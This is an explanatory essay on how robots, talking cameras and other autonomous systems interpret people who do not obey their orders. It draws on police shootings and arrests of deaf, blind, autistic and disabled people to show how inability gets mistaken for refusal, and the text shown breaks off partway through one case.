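# How autonomous systems should interpret a human who does not comply with their instructions

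## Machines that give people orders

Security robots, sentry guns, cameras with loudspeakers, drones and ordinary software now give people instructions. Each needs a rule for what to do when a person does not comply. The rule matters most when the machine is armed or can summon someone who is. People ignore orders for many reasons, only a few of which make them dangerous.

A patrol robot in a car park at eleven at night detects a woman standing next to a car and plays a message telling her to leave. Half a minute later she is still there. She may be breaking into the car, or it may be hers, with a dead battery and a tow truck twenty minutes away. She may be deaf, speak no English, or assume the message is meant for someone else. She may also have understood it and decided that she does not take orders from a robot. If the robot only checks whether she has left, it gets the same result in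 all of these cases.

*Noncompliance* is the observed fact that a person has not done what they were instructed to do, whatever the reason. *Refusal* is noncompliance by a person who received and understood the order, could carry it out and chose not to. *Inability* covers any state in which a willing person cannot comply, because the order did not reach them, they did not understand it or they could not physically do it. *Hostile intent* is a present intention to harm people. Military rules use the phrase slightly differently, to mean the perceived threat of an imminent attack, so it depends as much on the soldier's judgement as on facts about the other person.

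People who refuse a robot's orders usually don't intend to attack. A car thief who ignores the robot probably just wants to steal a catalytic converter, while an attacker might obey every instruction until close enough to strike. Some refusal is play. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* recounts how a patrol robot from the company Daxbot demanded that an onlooker in Tempe, Arizona, "leave the premises" and the onlooker outwitted it. Adam Pioth, who posted the video, visited the robots often and wrote them a fond goodbye on Instagram when they disappeared.

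The encounter in the car park has five stages: order, receipt, observation, inference and response. The robot issues the order through a *channel*, such as speech, text, light, gesture or touch. The woman may or may not receive and understand it. Sensors then record what she does during the *timeout*, the period after which the system counts a lack of response as noncompliance. The system then infers why she is still there. Its response usually comes from an *escalation ladder*, an ordered list of responses from a warning up to force, with a rule for moving from each to the next.

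Several commercial systems leave out the inference. They go straight from observation to response, with a timer in between.

### Who decides what

*Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, describes autonomy as a spectrum. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot remotely. Under supervisory control, the robot carries out a task while a person watches and can override it. Under executive control, a person sets a broad goal, such as patrolling a lot, and the robot does the rest. The paper adds that one robot can sit at different points on the spectrum for different tasks. This matters for machines that give orders because a robot that drives itself may still have a person doing all the talking.

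Fixed cameras with loudspeakers are the most automated of these machines. *Announcing AI-Powered Deterrence* (2025), from the American camera company Verkada, describes a typical sequence. The system detects a person and plays a message written by the customer, saying that this is private property. If the person stays, AI generates a second message that describes their clothing, then a third that threatens immediate action. If they still don't leave, the system raises an alarm, which can mean a siren, a live guard on the speaker, calls to a contact list or a police dispatch. The feature had moved from beta to full availability by February 2026, when Security Today covered it in *Verkada Launches AI-powered Deterrence* (2026).

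According to Verkada's setup guide, *Configure AI-Powered Deterrence*, the first message plays about three seconds after the trigger, and one recommended setting raises the alarm after a minute of loitering. People draw the zones and choose the timers in advance. After that, the software alone selects whom to address, what to say and when to stop warning. A human operator (a person who supervises a system and can approve, refuse or stop its actions) can check the video once the alarm is raised.

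The guide makes the later messages depend on whether "motion or loitering continues" and lists no condition that depends on what the person says. So if a woman shouts back that her battery is dead, her reply has no effect on the documented triggers. Yet Verkada encourages such replies by using realistic voices to make it feel as though a real agent is watching. LVT's *Eliminate Trespassing with Targeted AI Deterrence* similarly advertises a competing product as creating "the powerful illusion of a live guard". Its warnings play without human involvement once somebody outstays a loitering timer or crosses a boundary, though staff can still cut in and speak. Anybody who believes a guard is there will reasonably try to explain themselves, but there may be nobody listening. Verkada also suggests using the system to deter people from sleeping on a business's property, though someone who is asleep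 may not hear a spoken warning.

Patrol robots tend to hand over to people sooner. The Denver Post's *2 robots patrol Denver parking garages, curbing thefts, vandalism* (2023) describes two unarmed 420-pound robots from Knightscope. When a person lingered too long, the robot counted down from five and then called human guards. It detected only that someone had lingered and left everything else to the guards. *Viabot's sweeping robot is also a surveillance platform* (Stan, 2026) describes a car-park sweeper whose sensors similarly flag loitering to human staff.

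Chinese cities use robots to enforce everyday rules. In Hangzhou, traffic robots detect riders who stop over the line or ride without a helmet, and tell them to correct the violation. After three ignored reminders, the system sends the evidence to a police warning centre, the state newspaper People's Daily reports in *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026). A patrol robot in a Beijing park detects smoking and plays preset reminders, according to Global Times' *72 robot ‘employees’ deployed across 14 Beijing parks* (2026).

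Some machines that look autonomous relay orders from a person. WSB-TV (2026) showed a robot dog at an Atlanta apartment complex shouting "Move away! Get back!" at two teenagers near parked cars, who then ran. Bryan Dinner, who heads Undaunted, the company behind the dogs, told the station that a person speaks through every robot. Unlike the timers in the camera systems, that person can hear an excuse and believe it.

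Police keep people in charge of their robots, at least on paper. The New York Police Department's *Remote Controlled Robots* policy of February 4, 2026, covers three "tactical" models, including the four-legged Digidog. A trained operator stays at the scene, controls the robot continuously and can talk with people near it through two-way audio. The policy bars arming the robots or using them for routine patrol, traffic enforcement, crowd control or immobilizing a suspect. Under these rules, the car-park encounter should never happen with a Digidog. The policy does not govern private security firms, which operate the car-park robots.

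In the war in Ukraine, soldiers have also surrendered to remotely controlled machines. *A Ukrainian drone with a loudspeaker captured five occupiers* (2026), published by the Ukrainian military outlet ArmyInform, reports that a brigade used the drone to capture two Russian soldiers, who then recorded an appeal that persuaded three more to surrender. It also reports that Russian commanders shelled their own men during the surrender. If so, a soldier who hears the order and stays in the trench may be afraid of being shelled if he obeys. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that three other Russians surrendered to a remotely piloted ground vehicle near Lyman in January, likely the first recorded case of its kind. When a machine is remotely piloted, the pilot still judges whether a soldier has surrendered.

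A wrong inference could kill somebody fastest when the machine is an armed sentry. StrategyPage (2020) reports that South Korea's Super aEgis II, a turret with a 12.7mm machine gun, can detect a person up to 3,000 meters away in daylight and deliver a spoken warning at that distance. Sound takes nearly nine seconds to travel that far, so a short timeout could be mostly over before the person hears anything. The turret detects people automatically, but it normally works under a remote human operator who handles several turrets at once. According to the defense publisher Janes, an unarmed robot that runs on a rail can automatically sound a warning when it detects unusual movement, or alert a control center.

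Software also gives orders, with less physical risk. A bank texts a customer asking them to confirm a payment and blocks the card if they don't reply. An AI agent asks its user to approve a step within ten minutes and treats silence as a no or a yes, depending on its configuration. Such programs often handle the whole process, including the penalty, and a person gets involved only if the customer complains.

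### How many are in service

There is no full count of US security-robot deployments, but the nonprofit outlet Proof News, using news articles and calls to contract holders, found at least 21 since 2015 and determined that at least 13 had ended. 404 Media published the findings, and Iowa Public Radio covered them on August 19, 2026, in *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops*. One robot left the Times Square subway station when its pilot program expired in 2024. San Antonio's airport dropped another after a month, partly because it did not respond efficiently to door alarms. A third patrolled a parking garage in Dublin, Ohio, until the city ended the program with no arrests, tickets or criminal cases, according to Fox News' *Cyber expert says 'Robo-Cops' are a reality that 'could' happen*.

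The Proof News count, which suggests the technology is in retreat, probably misses a good deal. Undaunted told Urbanize Atlanta in May 2026 that it was about to pass 90 deployed robots in Atlanta alone. That figure is the company's own, and it counts robots, while Proof News counted deployments. Still, Undaunted's client list names 15 properties across just three landlords, which is hard to reconcile with a national total near 21. Neither Undaunted's figure nor the Proof News count includes talking cameras, which need no robot.

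Hangzhou's 15 robots started work on May 1, 2026, and by late June had issued more than 25,000 warnings in under 650 hours of service. People's Daily does not report how many riders ignored all three reminders, which would be the most useful figure. *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025) reports that, by Boston Dynamics' count, more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the US and Canada use its robot Spot, which New York calls Digidog. South Korea plans to cut the troops at guard posts near its northern border from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040 and replace many of them with AI surveillance, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). The plan covers surveillance, not shooting, but it would leave fewer soldiers to check in person on whoever the system detects.

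### Why the evidence comes from police and soldiers

There are few records of autonomous systems using force on people for not complying. Isaacs and colleagues call police use of force by robot rare. In their best-known example, Dallas police decided in 2016 to kill an active shooter after negotiations broke down, and did so with explosives attached to a bomb-disposal robot.

There is little public record of milder encounters. The NYPD does not record or keep video or audio from its tactical robots, so if a deaf man failed to answer a Digidog, there would be no robot footage of it. LVT logs what its units broadcast and when, but the log is for the customer.

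Police officers and soldiers, by contrast, have long given orders, waited for a response and escalated in public, often on camera, and courts have sometimes reviewed these encounters second by second. These records make it possible to see which stage failed. The comparison with machines works best for receipt. A deaf man will not hear an order whether it comes from an officer or a loudspeaker, and a person with dementia may not understand it in either case. Because these failures arise between the person and the channel, there is little reason to expect machines to avoid them.

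The comparison with police works much less well for how a machine should respond. An officer who shoots a man for reaching into a pocket often cites fear of being killed in the next second. A robot has no such fear, and nobody needs to shoot a person to save a robot. Dinner said of the Atlanta dogs, "Nobody's in harm's way." A machine can wait, back off or ask again, and where no bystander is at risk, doing so loses a few minutes and perhaps some property. So a rule that excuses a frightened officer should not apply to a machine by default. Designers can still program a machine to reach the conclusion a frightened officer would. According to Military Periscope, South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun treats any person entering the Demilitarized Zone as an enemy.

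Machines perceive some things better than human officers and others worse. Thermal cameras can detect a person an officer would miss in the dark, but the NYPD lists restricted camera angles, poor lighting and transmission faults as common limitations of unmanned ground vehicles. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told Proof News that AI decision systems can perform "miserably" outside their training data. People who move, speak or react unusually are currently the most likely to fall outside that data, though vision models are improving quickly and this weakness may not last.

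People may also behave differently in front of a machine. When Massachusetts police sent the robot dog Spot to corner a hostage-taker, its operator, John Ragosa, thought the man was stunned and wondering "What is this dog?" A person stunned by a robot may not take in its instructions, and archives of police encounters will not show how common this is.

The police and military cases are also a skewed sample, since they became public mostly because somebody died or nearly did. They can show how an order led to a shooting, but they are little help in estimating how often that happens, because hardly anyone records the cases in which a person did not answer, got a second explanation and went home.

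## Orders that were not heard, not seen or not possible to obey

Police in Oklahoma City shot and killed Magdiel Sanchez, a 35-year-old deaf man, outside his home on September 19, 2017. He had not heard their order, and they fired even though his neighbours were shouting that he could not hear.

The police were looking for a vehicle that Sanchez's father had been driving in a hit-and-run. Lieutenant Matthew Lindsey came to the house and found Sanchez on the porch, holding a two-foot metal pipe with a leather loop, Connecticut Public (2017) reported. Lindsey called for backup, and Sergeant Chris Barnes arrived. By then, according to a witness in Route Fifty's *When Police Officers Don't Know About the ADA* (2017) (the ADA is the Americans with Disabilities Act), Lindsey had ordered Sanchez to drop the pipe and the neighbours had started shouting. Lindsey used his Taser. Barnes fired five shots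 from about ten feet, according to NonDoc (2017), a local news site.

Neither officer wore a body camera, because the department had about 100 and needed about 300. As a result, there is no footage to show how much time passed between the first order and the first shot.

According to Mic's *Police shooting of deaf man shows, yet again, how police fail people*, a neighbour, Julio Rayos, said that he, his daughter and about six other people screamed at the officers that Sanchez was deaf. Captain Bo Mathews told reporters that the warnings came before the shots, but that neither officer had heard them. In the Los Angeles Times (2017), he attributed this to tunnel vision, saying that an officer facing a weapon can "lock in to just the person that has the weapon". Mathews added that he didn't know exactly what the two officers had been thinking.

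The district attorney, David Prater, cleared both officers that December, and his reasons went beyond Sanchez's silence. The officers had seen Sanchez smash a plastic table with the pipe, and he then came towards them. Sanchez's father told investigators that his son sometimes flew into violent rages. The pipe weighed two pounds, and at his press conference Prater hit the floor with it and told reporters, "This will kill you." He also argued that Sanchez did not die because he was deaf. The officers wore uniforms, drove marked cars with the emergency lights on and signalled to him to put the pipe down. The Associated Press report *Prosecutor Declines To Charge Officer In Deaf Man's Killing* quotes Prater as saying that "you don't have to hear" to understand what the officers wanted.

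Prater is partly right. A deaf man can tell from flashing lights and a uniform that the police have arrived, and from a drawn gun that they are alarmed, but not what they want him to do with his hands. Neighbours said Sanchez carried the pipe to fend off stray dogs and also gestured with it to communicate, so obeying an order to drop it would have meant giving up one of his ways of answering. His family said he was developmentally disabled as well as completely deaf. He may have understood the officers' signals and advanced anyway, or he may have been trying to explain himself, and the two would look much alike from ten feet away.

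Melvin Hall, one of the family's lawyers, disputed a different part of the account. He said the officers had kept following Sanchez on his own property and had made "no effort to fall back to a safe position". This objection holds even if Prater is right about the signals, because a man with a two-foot pipe is a serious danger at ten feet but much less of one at fifty, where an officer also has time to listen to the neighbours.

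### A few seconds to obey

A video recorded the shooting of John T. Williams, a Native American woodcarver, in Seattle on August 30, 2010. Williams was walking with a knife and a plank of wood he had been carving. Officer Ian Birk switched on his car's lights, got out, shouted at him to drop the knife, and 4.6 seconds later fired four times. The Stranger's *Eight Days*, a report from the inquest, puts the whole encounter at ten seconds.

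Birk testified that Williams had set his jaw and raised the knife. Birk said he could see the blade when he gave the order for the third time and decided to fire. Two passers-by told the inquest that they saw neither a threat nor a brandished knife, according to The Stranger. All four bullets hit Williams in the right side, which Seattle Weekly took to mean that he was not facing Birk. Anonymous sources told the Seattle Times that investigators had found the three-inch knife folded shut.

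Williams was deaf in one ear, as Colorlines noted, and some accounts state as fact that he did not hear the order. Nobody can now establish that, and it may matter less than it seems, because even a pedestrian with perfect hearing has to notice a shout, work out that it is meant for him, find out who is shouting and why, and then open his hand. Three orders in 4.6 seconds leave about a second and a half for each, and each new shout interrupts his response to the last one. He could be unable to comply simply because he needs a few more seconds.

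The Seattle police department's Firearms Review Board found the shooting unjustified. The board accepted that Birk had grounds to stop Williams and investigate. But KNKX's *Woodcarver fatal shooting not justified, says Seattle Police board* (2011) reports that the board concluded Birk had created the situation in which he felt he had to fire. He had not properly identified himself as a police officer, given clear instructions, called for backup or stayed 21 feet from an armed person. The county prosecutor did not charge him, because state law protected officers from a homicide charge unless there was evidence of malice or bad faith. Birk resigned within hours of the board's finding.

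Tyron McAlpin, who is deaf and has cerebral palsy, had even less time to respond. On August 19, 2024, he was walking home across a car park in Phoenix. Staff at a nearby shop had called the police about an aggressive white man. That man told the officers that McAlpin, who is Black, had attacked him, and they drove after McAlpin without checking the story with the staff. CNN's *Bodycam video shows Phoenix police punching and tasing a deaf man* describes footage in which Officer Benjamin Harris calls from his car, "Hey buddy, stop where you're at," and tells McAlpin to have a seat. Atlanta Black Star reports that officers first used force within two seconds of the patrol car pulling up.

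The two sides disagree about who attacked whom. Harris wrote that McAlpin swung at his head several times with closed fists, and the police said McAlpin had taken a "fighting stance". The police union described two uniformed officers "coming under immediate attack". In CNN's account of the video, Harris reaches out first, while McAlpin's arms are at his sides. McAlpin then raises his arms, and less than a second later the two are fighting. About 90 minutes after the arrest, McAlpin told a hospital interpreter that he had been trying to point to his ears, according to ABC15's *New video in Phoenix's violent arrest of deaf man with cerebral palsy*. His explanation is more credible than if he had first given it in a lawsuit, because he could not yet have known how the police would describe his stance.

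Once McAlpin was face down, Harris shouted at him to put his hands behind his back. Two officers were holding him down, and one of his hands was still in front of his body. When he lifted his head slightly, the second officer, Kyle Sue, punched it. Harris also used his Taser on McAlpin. Even if McAlpin had heard this order, he probably could not have obeyed it.

McAlpin's partner had been on a video call with him in sign language since before the police stopped him. She arrived soon after the officers handcuffed him and told them that he was deaf and had cerebral palsy. McAlpin's lawyers, Showalter and Channell (2025), allege in *Complaint* that the officers dismissed this and left it out of their reports. Her explanation came too late to prevent the punches, but there was still time to reconsider the charges of assault and resisting arrest. Instead, McAlpin spent 23 days in jail. The county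 attorney dropped all the charges in October, after local television had broadcast the video.

Reviews of the officers' conduct reached different conclusions. The union said an internal investigation had found both men within policy, but the police chief identified violations and suspended three officers for 24 hours each without pay, according to the Phoenix Police Department's *Police Chief Issues Suspensions in McAlpin case*. A board of residents that hears appeals in private later cancelled Harris's suspension and reduced Sue's to a written reprimand, according to ABC15's *Suspensions canceled for Phoenix cops who punched, tased deaf man*. McAlpin's lawsuit continues.

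### Gestures taken for resistance

Deaf people who realise someone is shouting at them often answer with their hands. Jonathan Meister says police in Hawthorne, California, beat him unconscious because he did this. Most public information about his case comes from his lawsuit against the city, though part of it draws on the officers' reports.

On the evening of February 13, 2013, Meister, who is deaf, was collecting snowboarding gear from his former housemates' backyard, as they had agreed. Neighbours called out to him and, when he didn't answer, reported a burglary. Accounts of his first contact with the police differ. According to LAist's *Police Beat, Tasered Deaf Man Trying To Use Sign Language, Lawsuit Says* (2014), Meister walked over to the officers and gestured to them. According to Mukherji's *Deaf Man Sues Over Police Beating, Taser Use*, he missed an order to stop loading boxes,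 then turned round and signed.

The suit alleges that the officers took hold of Meister's wrists and that he jumped back because he needed his hands to explain that he could type on his phone. According to the officers' own reports, one of them then tried to put him in a carotid hold, which squeezes the arteries of the neck, and kneed him twice in the abdomen when that failed. Other officers punched him and used a Taser on him. The officers said he had become "increasingly more aggressive and violent" and arrested him, but the authorities later dropped the charges.

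Both sides may be describing the same movements. Meister did pull away, and he stayed on his feet while several people tried to bring him down. The suit attributes his staying upright to instinct from playing club rugby, but an officer who thinks he has caught a burglar will see it as resistance. A man who signs also cannot explain himself while someone holds his wrists, as a hearing man could, so he has to pull free to communicate.

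In 2019, John Kelley and his wife were arguing in American Sign Language by a roadside in San Marcos, Texas, and somebody in a nearby house mistook the signing for a domestic disturbance. Kelley had walked off to calm down when a police car drove up and shone its lights on him. He says he told the officers he was deaf, and they tased him three times. An officer blocked his wife when she tried to explain. The Daily Moth's *Deaf Austin man sues police after tasing incident* describes a note that one of the officers typed for him afterwards, explaining that they had thought he might be reaching for a weapon and "obviously wouldn't have tased you in the beginning" had they known he was deaf.

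According to Kelley's account of the video, one of the three officers could fingerspell (spell out words with the hand). If so, the police had a suitable way to communicate and never used it. None of the officers faced discipline, and Kelley sued.

Talila Lewis directs Heard, a volunteer group that logs police violence against deaf people. Lewis told Mic that in many of its cases police had mistaken attempts to communicate for aggression. The log relies largely on what people report to the group, so it can't show how often signing goes smoothly. But the cases suggest that trying to correct the mistake makes it worse, because a deaf man who tries harder to explain, with bigger and faster gestures, looks more dangerous to somebody who already sees the gestures as aggression.

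### Not seeing who is shouting

In October 2012, police in Chorley, in the north of England, were searching for a man with a sword. Colin Farmer, a blind man in his early sixties who had survived two strokes, was walking to a pub in the town. PC Stuart Wright mistook Farmer's white stick for the sword and shouted at him to stop. Farmer probably heard the order clearly, but he kept walking, and Wright fired a Taser into his back for five seconds. How long Wright waited before firing is not public.

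Sighted people can check who is giving a spoken order, and to whom, by turning round to see a uniform and where its wearer is looking. Farmer heard an unexplained shout from behind in a town centre and could not tell that it came from the police or was meant for him. He thought muggers were attacking him. According to The Independent, he cried out "I'm blind, I'm blind" as he collapsed, and Wright handcuffed him anyway.

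Considerable evidence contradicted Wright's reading even before the shout. Some of the reports described a skinhead in his twenties, according to *Blind man tasered by police who mistook walking stick for samurai sword* (Peachey, 2015). The police watchdog found that Farmer had been walking away and posed no threat, and that Wright had not taken reasonable steps to check for a sword. *Tasered blind man* (BBC News) reports that the watchdog also found Wright had ignored radio instructions about how to carry out the search. Farmer lay in handcuffs until the next officer arrived and Wright told that officer, "I think I've got the wrong person."

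Lancashire police apologised for what Wright did, which an assistant chief constable called a "dreadful mistake" made on a "reasonable and honestly held belief" (*Policeman must apologise to blind man he shot with Taser*, The Guardian, 2014). A disciplinary panel decided that his actions fell short of gross incompetence, gave him an improvement notice and told him to apologise in person. The police settled Farmer's claim in 2015. Farmer's lawyer said they had admitted using unreasonable force and failing to carry out a proper risk assessment.

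Nearly every belief in these cases can fairly be called "honestly held". That tells a designer very little, because a machine that mistakes a stick for a sword is not being dishonest either. It matters how much the officer checked the belief before firing the Taser, and the watchdog found too little checking.

Bright light can also keep a person from understanding an order. In 2019, Brady Mistic, a deaf man, had just got out of his car at a laundromat in Idaho Springs, Colorado, when the lights of a police cruiser blinded him, according to Michigan Public's *A Deaf Man Who Couldn't Hear Police Commands Was Tased* (2021). Two officers started shouting, then tased him, and he spent four months in jail. Prater had counted police lights among the ways Sanchez should have understood what was happening, but a bright light pointed at the eyes can stop someone from seeing the faces and hands they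 rely on to understand others.

### Orders that nobody could obey

Tyre Nichols could hear and see the Memphis police officers who stopped his car on January 7, 2023, and he spoke their language, but for much of the next 13 minutes he could not comply with their commands. For the New York Times analysis *71 commands in 13 minutes*, Stein, Cardia and Reneau synchronised body-camera and street-camera footage and counted at least 71 commands, about one every 11 seconds. Many overlapped or contradicted each other.

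The trouble began when three officers screamed at Nichols to get on the ground without telling him that they wanted him to lie down. He sat down and pointed out that he was on the ground, but they kept shouting the same words with growing fury. One finally shouted, "On your stomach." Three seconds later, an officer pepper-sprayed him in the face.

Nichols then ran. He was not complying, and he was probably refusing to, though he had every reason to be frightened. Officers caught him a few hundred yards away and demanded that he give them his hands while one officer gripped his left arm and another his right. They told him to lie flat when he was already on the ground and barely conscious. Later they hit him with a baton and shouted "Give us your hands" while one officer pinned his arms behind his back and another held his handcuffed wrist. Nichols died in hospital three days later, and Memphis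 fired five officers.

The officers' conduct cannot all be put down to misunderstanding. A camera recorded one officer saying, after Nichols fled, that he hoped the others would "stomp his ass". Experts told the Times that the beating was an extreme case of police punishing people for perceived disrespect. The officers' written reports were also unreliable. *What to know about the video showing Tyre Nichols' fatal beating* (Associated Press) found that they described a starkly different scene from the one in the video.

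Autonomous systems can give people the kind of contradictory and impossible orders that Nichols was given, even without malice. A drone can order a man to stay where he is while a loudspeaker on the fence orders him to leave. A robot can keep telling him to use the only exit while blocking it. If the software checks only whether he has done as he was told, it will log each impossible order as a new act of noncompliance, and 71 such entries would look like persistent defiance. Police training typically calls for one officer to give clear, specific commands, which addresses the contradictions but doesn't settle whether someone who sits down has obeyed an order to get on the ground. Whoever writes the order has to decide in advance what will count as obeying it.

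### Word that did not arrive in time

Two lawsuits and complaints from 2026 allege similar failures, and neither has yet been tested as the Seattle or Chorley cases were. On August 9, sheriff's deputies with guns drawn entered a motel room in Henrietta, New York, after a call that Gregory Kase, who was deaf, was suicidal. They shot and killed him. His wife says that she told the 911 operator "expressly, that he was deaf", and that nobody passed it on (WXXI News, 2026, *Wife of man killed by sheriff deputies claims 911 failed to relay*). The city answered a day later that it had listened to all three of her calls and that she never mentioned his deafness (Fanelli, 2026, *City says wife of suicidal man never told 911 operators*). A federal complaint against the sheriff's office followed in November (Fanelli, 2026, *Federal complaint filed against Monroe County Sheriff's Office in August shooting*).

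The recordings should settle whether Kase's wife told the operator that he could not hear, which the city disputes. If she did, the information was lost between the operator and the deputies. Otherwise, a short question such as "can he hear?" might have brought it out. In either case, the best time to learn that speech would not work was before anyone entered the room.

In the other case, officers in Apache Junction, Arizona, killed Charles Back, a 69-year-old veteran, after mistaking his BB gun for a handgun. His family says he was deaf and could not hear the order to drop it (Sosin, 2026, *Lawsuit*). Back's case is harder than Farmer's because a second glance is enough to tell a white stick from a sword, while a BB gun can look like a handgun even after a long look. Whether Back heard the order therefore matters more, since officers could not have told that he was harmless from the object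 alone.

Officers sometimes learn that a person is deaf and still don't change how they treat him. In a Phoenix case that the US Justice Department documented, officers restrained a deaf man and pressed his head and neck down for 20 minutes. They kept shouting at him and threatening him after someone told them he was deaf, Phoenix New Times reports.

Training is the usual remedy, and Oklahoma City had tried it. According to the National Association of the Deaf, the Oklahoma Association of the Deaf sued the city's police in 1978 over arrests of deaf people, and formal training followed. After Sanchez's death, the two associations said that more of the same training was not the answer. Eve Hill, a former Justice Department official, told Route Fifty that the training fades because officers rarely meet a deaf person while they still remember the course. When McAlpin's lawyer asked Harris about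 training on people with hearing loss, Harris said it had been about seven years ago and he didn't really remember much of it. If someone has written a rule about deaf people into the software, an autonomous system has the advantage of applying it reliably however much time has passed.

### What the cases share

In nearly all of these encounters the officers relied on speech, and when spoken orders failed they gave more of them. Sanchez is the main exception because the officers also signalled to him, though it is disputed whether the signals gave him enough information. Each person also had an object or made a gesture that looked threatening to someone already expecting a threat: a pipe, a carving knife, a white stick, or hands moving towards the ears.

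Where the time allowed has been measured, it was very short. McAlpin had about two seconds, Nichols had three between the first clear order and the pepper spray, and Williams had 4.6. Verkada recommends a one-minute loitering setting for its talking cameras, which is generous by comparison. A minute would probably have saved Williams, who may have needed only a chance to turn round. It would have helped a deaf man much less, because he might still not hear the order.

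Neighbours, wives and the people on the ground tried to correct the officers, mostly early enough to help. Sanchez's neighbours were shouting before Barnes fired. Kelley says he identified himself before the first shock. Even Farmer's cry could have spared him the handcuffs. Officers did not hear these people, did not believe them or kept them back. A microphone is not subject to tunnel vision and could easily have picked up eight people yelling in Oklahoma City, but that helps only if the software uses what they say. Verkada's documented triggers do not include speech, so the neighbours' shouts would not have changed its system's response.

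## Orders that were not understood or that caused distress

Autism, intellectual disability, dementia, brain injury and psychosis can all leave a person unable to obey an order, even if they heard every word. They do so in different ways, so a response that helps one person can make things worse for another.

The American Civil Liberties Union's *Police Kill Disabled People with Frightening Regularity* explains that people with brain injuries typically think and speak more slowly and are easily confused by sudden changes around them. It appeared days after police in Charlotte, North Carolina, shot and killed Keith Lamont Scott in 2016. His wife had shouted to the officers, "He has a TBI" (a traumatic brain injury), and that he had just taken his medicine. Prosecutors later concluded that Scott was armed and did not charge the officer, so his death is weak evidence that police mistook slowness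 for a threat. But his wife's warning gave the officers a reason to expect slow answers, whether or not he had a gun.

Many autistic people follow spoken orders as easily as anyone, but some take words literally. If an officer shouts "Do you want to get tased?", a literal listener may say no and carry on, because nobody told him to stop. Others repeat what they hear, which clinicians call echolalia. If a guard says "Get back" and the man answers "Get back", the guard will probably take it as a challenge. Noise can also hurt. In her memoir *Thinking in Pictures*, the autistic animal scientist Temple Grandin compares the loud noises of her childhood to a dentist's drill touching a nerve. Someone in that kind of pain may freeze, run or cover their ears, and covering their ears during an order looks very much like refusing to listen.

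A person with an intellectual disability may know the words of an order but not understand the situation. "Stop" is an easy word, but obeying it when a stranger shouts it depends on knowing what police are and what guns do. People with intellectual disabilities also often say yes to questions they haven't understood, so asking "Do you understand?" is a poor check.

A person with dementia may understand an order, start to obey it and forget it halfway. Each reminder is then new to them, though the system would log the earlier ones as ignored. Delirium, a sudden state of confusion that an infection can cause in old people, looks similar but can clear up within days.

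During psychosis, a person may hear voices or believe that the people around him want to kill him. The voices can distract him from an order, and a shouted order may confirm the belief. *The risks of autonomous weapons* (2022), an article on disability rights, warns that a weapon could interpret silence, shouting or unexpected movements as a risk and select the person as a target. This is a prediction, since nobody has used such weapons on a large scale. Talking cameras are already in use, and they may be a particularly bad way to give orders to someone in psychosis. Verkada's comment on what somebody is wearing, and hearing a disembodied voice do this is close to a classic symptom of schizophrenia. Somebody who has learned to ignore such voices may well ignore the camera too.

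No single adjustment works for all of these people. Extra time helps someone with a brain injury, but a person with dementia may forget the order in that time. Repeating the order helps the person with dementia but hurts the autistic person who is covering his ears.

### Two men whose carers tried to explain

Eyad al-Hallaq, a 32-year-old autistic Palestinian, was walking to a centre for people with disabilities in Jerusalem's Old City on May 30, 2020, when Israeli police shouted at him to stop. He panicked and ran. He had taken the same route every morning for six years, according to a UN Human Rights Office statement published by An-Najah News.

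Police said al-Hallaq had been carrying something that looked like a pistol, but he was unarmed. The Los Angeles Times' *Israeli police killing of autistic Palestinian man draws George Floyd parallel* (2020) reports that, according to his family, he wore a badge identifying him as having special needs. An officer chasing him could hardly have read it, but his carer, Warda Abu Hadid, says she told the officers repeatedly, in Hebrew, that he was disabled. The New Arab's *Israeli police knew Palestinian was disabled fatal shooting* also quotes a cousin who said that al-Hallaq didn't know what a police officer or a weapon was. If so, he could have understood the word "stop" without recognizing the stranger yelling it as a police officer.

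The police shot al-Hallaq in the leg. Jerusalem Story's *Hallaq family takes murder case against Israeli police supreme court* reports that he hid in a small room beside a rubbish container, where Abu Hadid had also taken cover, and pointed at her, screaming "I am with her! I am with her!" An officer shot him again and killed him. None of these accounts gives the time between the first shout and the first shot, but the encounter lasted long enough for a chase. SBS's *Israeli police officer need not have shot unarmed Palestinian man with disabilities* reports that the officer's commander told investigators he had ordered the officer to hold his fire and that al-Hallaq "was definitely not resisting".

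A Jerusalem court acquitted the officer of reckless homicide in July 2023. It found that he had made "an honest mistake", according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli court acquits officer killing autistic Palestinian* (2023). CNN reported that he was to return to active duty and join a commander's course. The family took the case to the Supreme Court.

The judge found the mistake understandable because the area had seen many attacks and because the officer arrived after others had already identified al-Hallaq as an armed terrorist, Israel National News reports. The first officers had based that conclusion on a suspicious object and a man who ran away, but the officer who killed him received it without their grounds for doubting it. This is also a risk when one automated system relies on another, for example when a camera sends a robot the label "armed" without recording how uncertain the detection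 was.

On July 18, 2016, police in North Miami, Florida, shot another carer, Charles Kinsey, although he had done nearly everything right. Kinsey worked at a group home and had gone to fetch Arnaldo Rios-Soto, an autistic resident in his twenties who had wandered away. A 911 caller had reported a man with a gun who might be suicidal. Police found Rios-Soto sitting in the road with a silver toy truck.

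Kinsey lay on his back with his hands in the air and shouted that Rios-Soto was holding a toy truck. He told Rios-Soto to lie down, but Rios-Soto stayed sitting. Officer Jonathan Aledda then fired three times with a rifle and hit Kinsey in the leg. The police union said Aledda had been aiming at Rios-Soto because he believed Kinsey was in danger. Kinsey said that when he asked why he had been shot, the officer replied, "I don't know." A jury convicted Aledda of culpable negligence in 2019, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in 2022.

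This encounter took minutes, so a longer timeout alone would not have prevented the shooting. The police needed to use what Kinsey was telling them. His injury also shows that complying does not protect a person if the officer is reacting to somebody else. A robot facing two people has to track which of them has obeyed and who else its response could hit.

### Three people holding knives

Al-Hallaq and Rios-Soto were unarmed. Victor Perez, Clare Nowland and Donald Burgess held knives, which police told them to put down.

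Victor Perez, a 17-year-old in Pocatello, Idaho, was autistic, had cerebral palsy and did not speak. On April 5, 2025, he got a kitchen knife with a nine-inch blade, and his grandfather, mother and sister struggled with him in the backyard for about 13 minutes. His sister, who was unarmed, spent much of that time trying to control him alone, and nobody was seriously hurt, according to East Idaho News' *Officers who shot and killed autistic teenager Victor Perez will not face* (2025). However, security video shows him chasing his grandfather and trying to hit him with the knife. A neighbour told 911 that a man who seemed drunk was trying to stab people.

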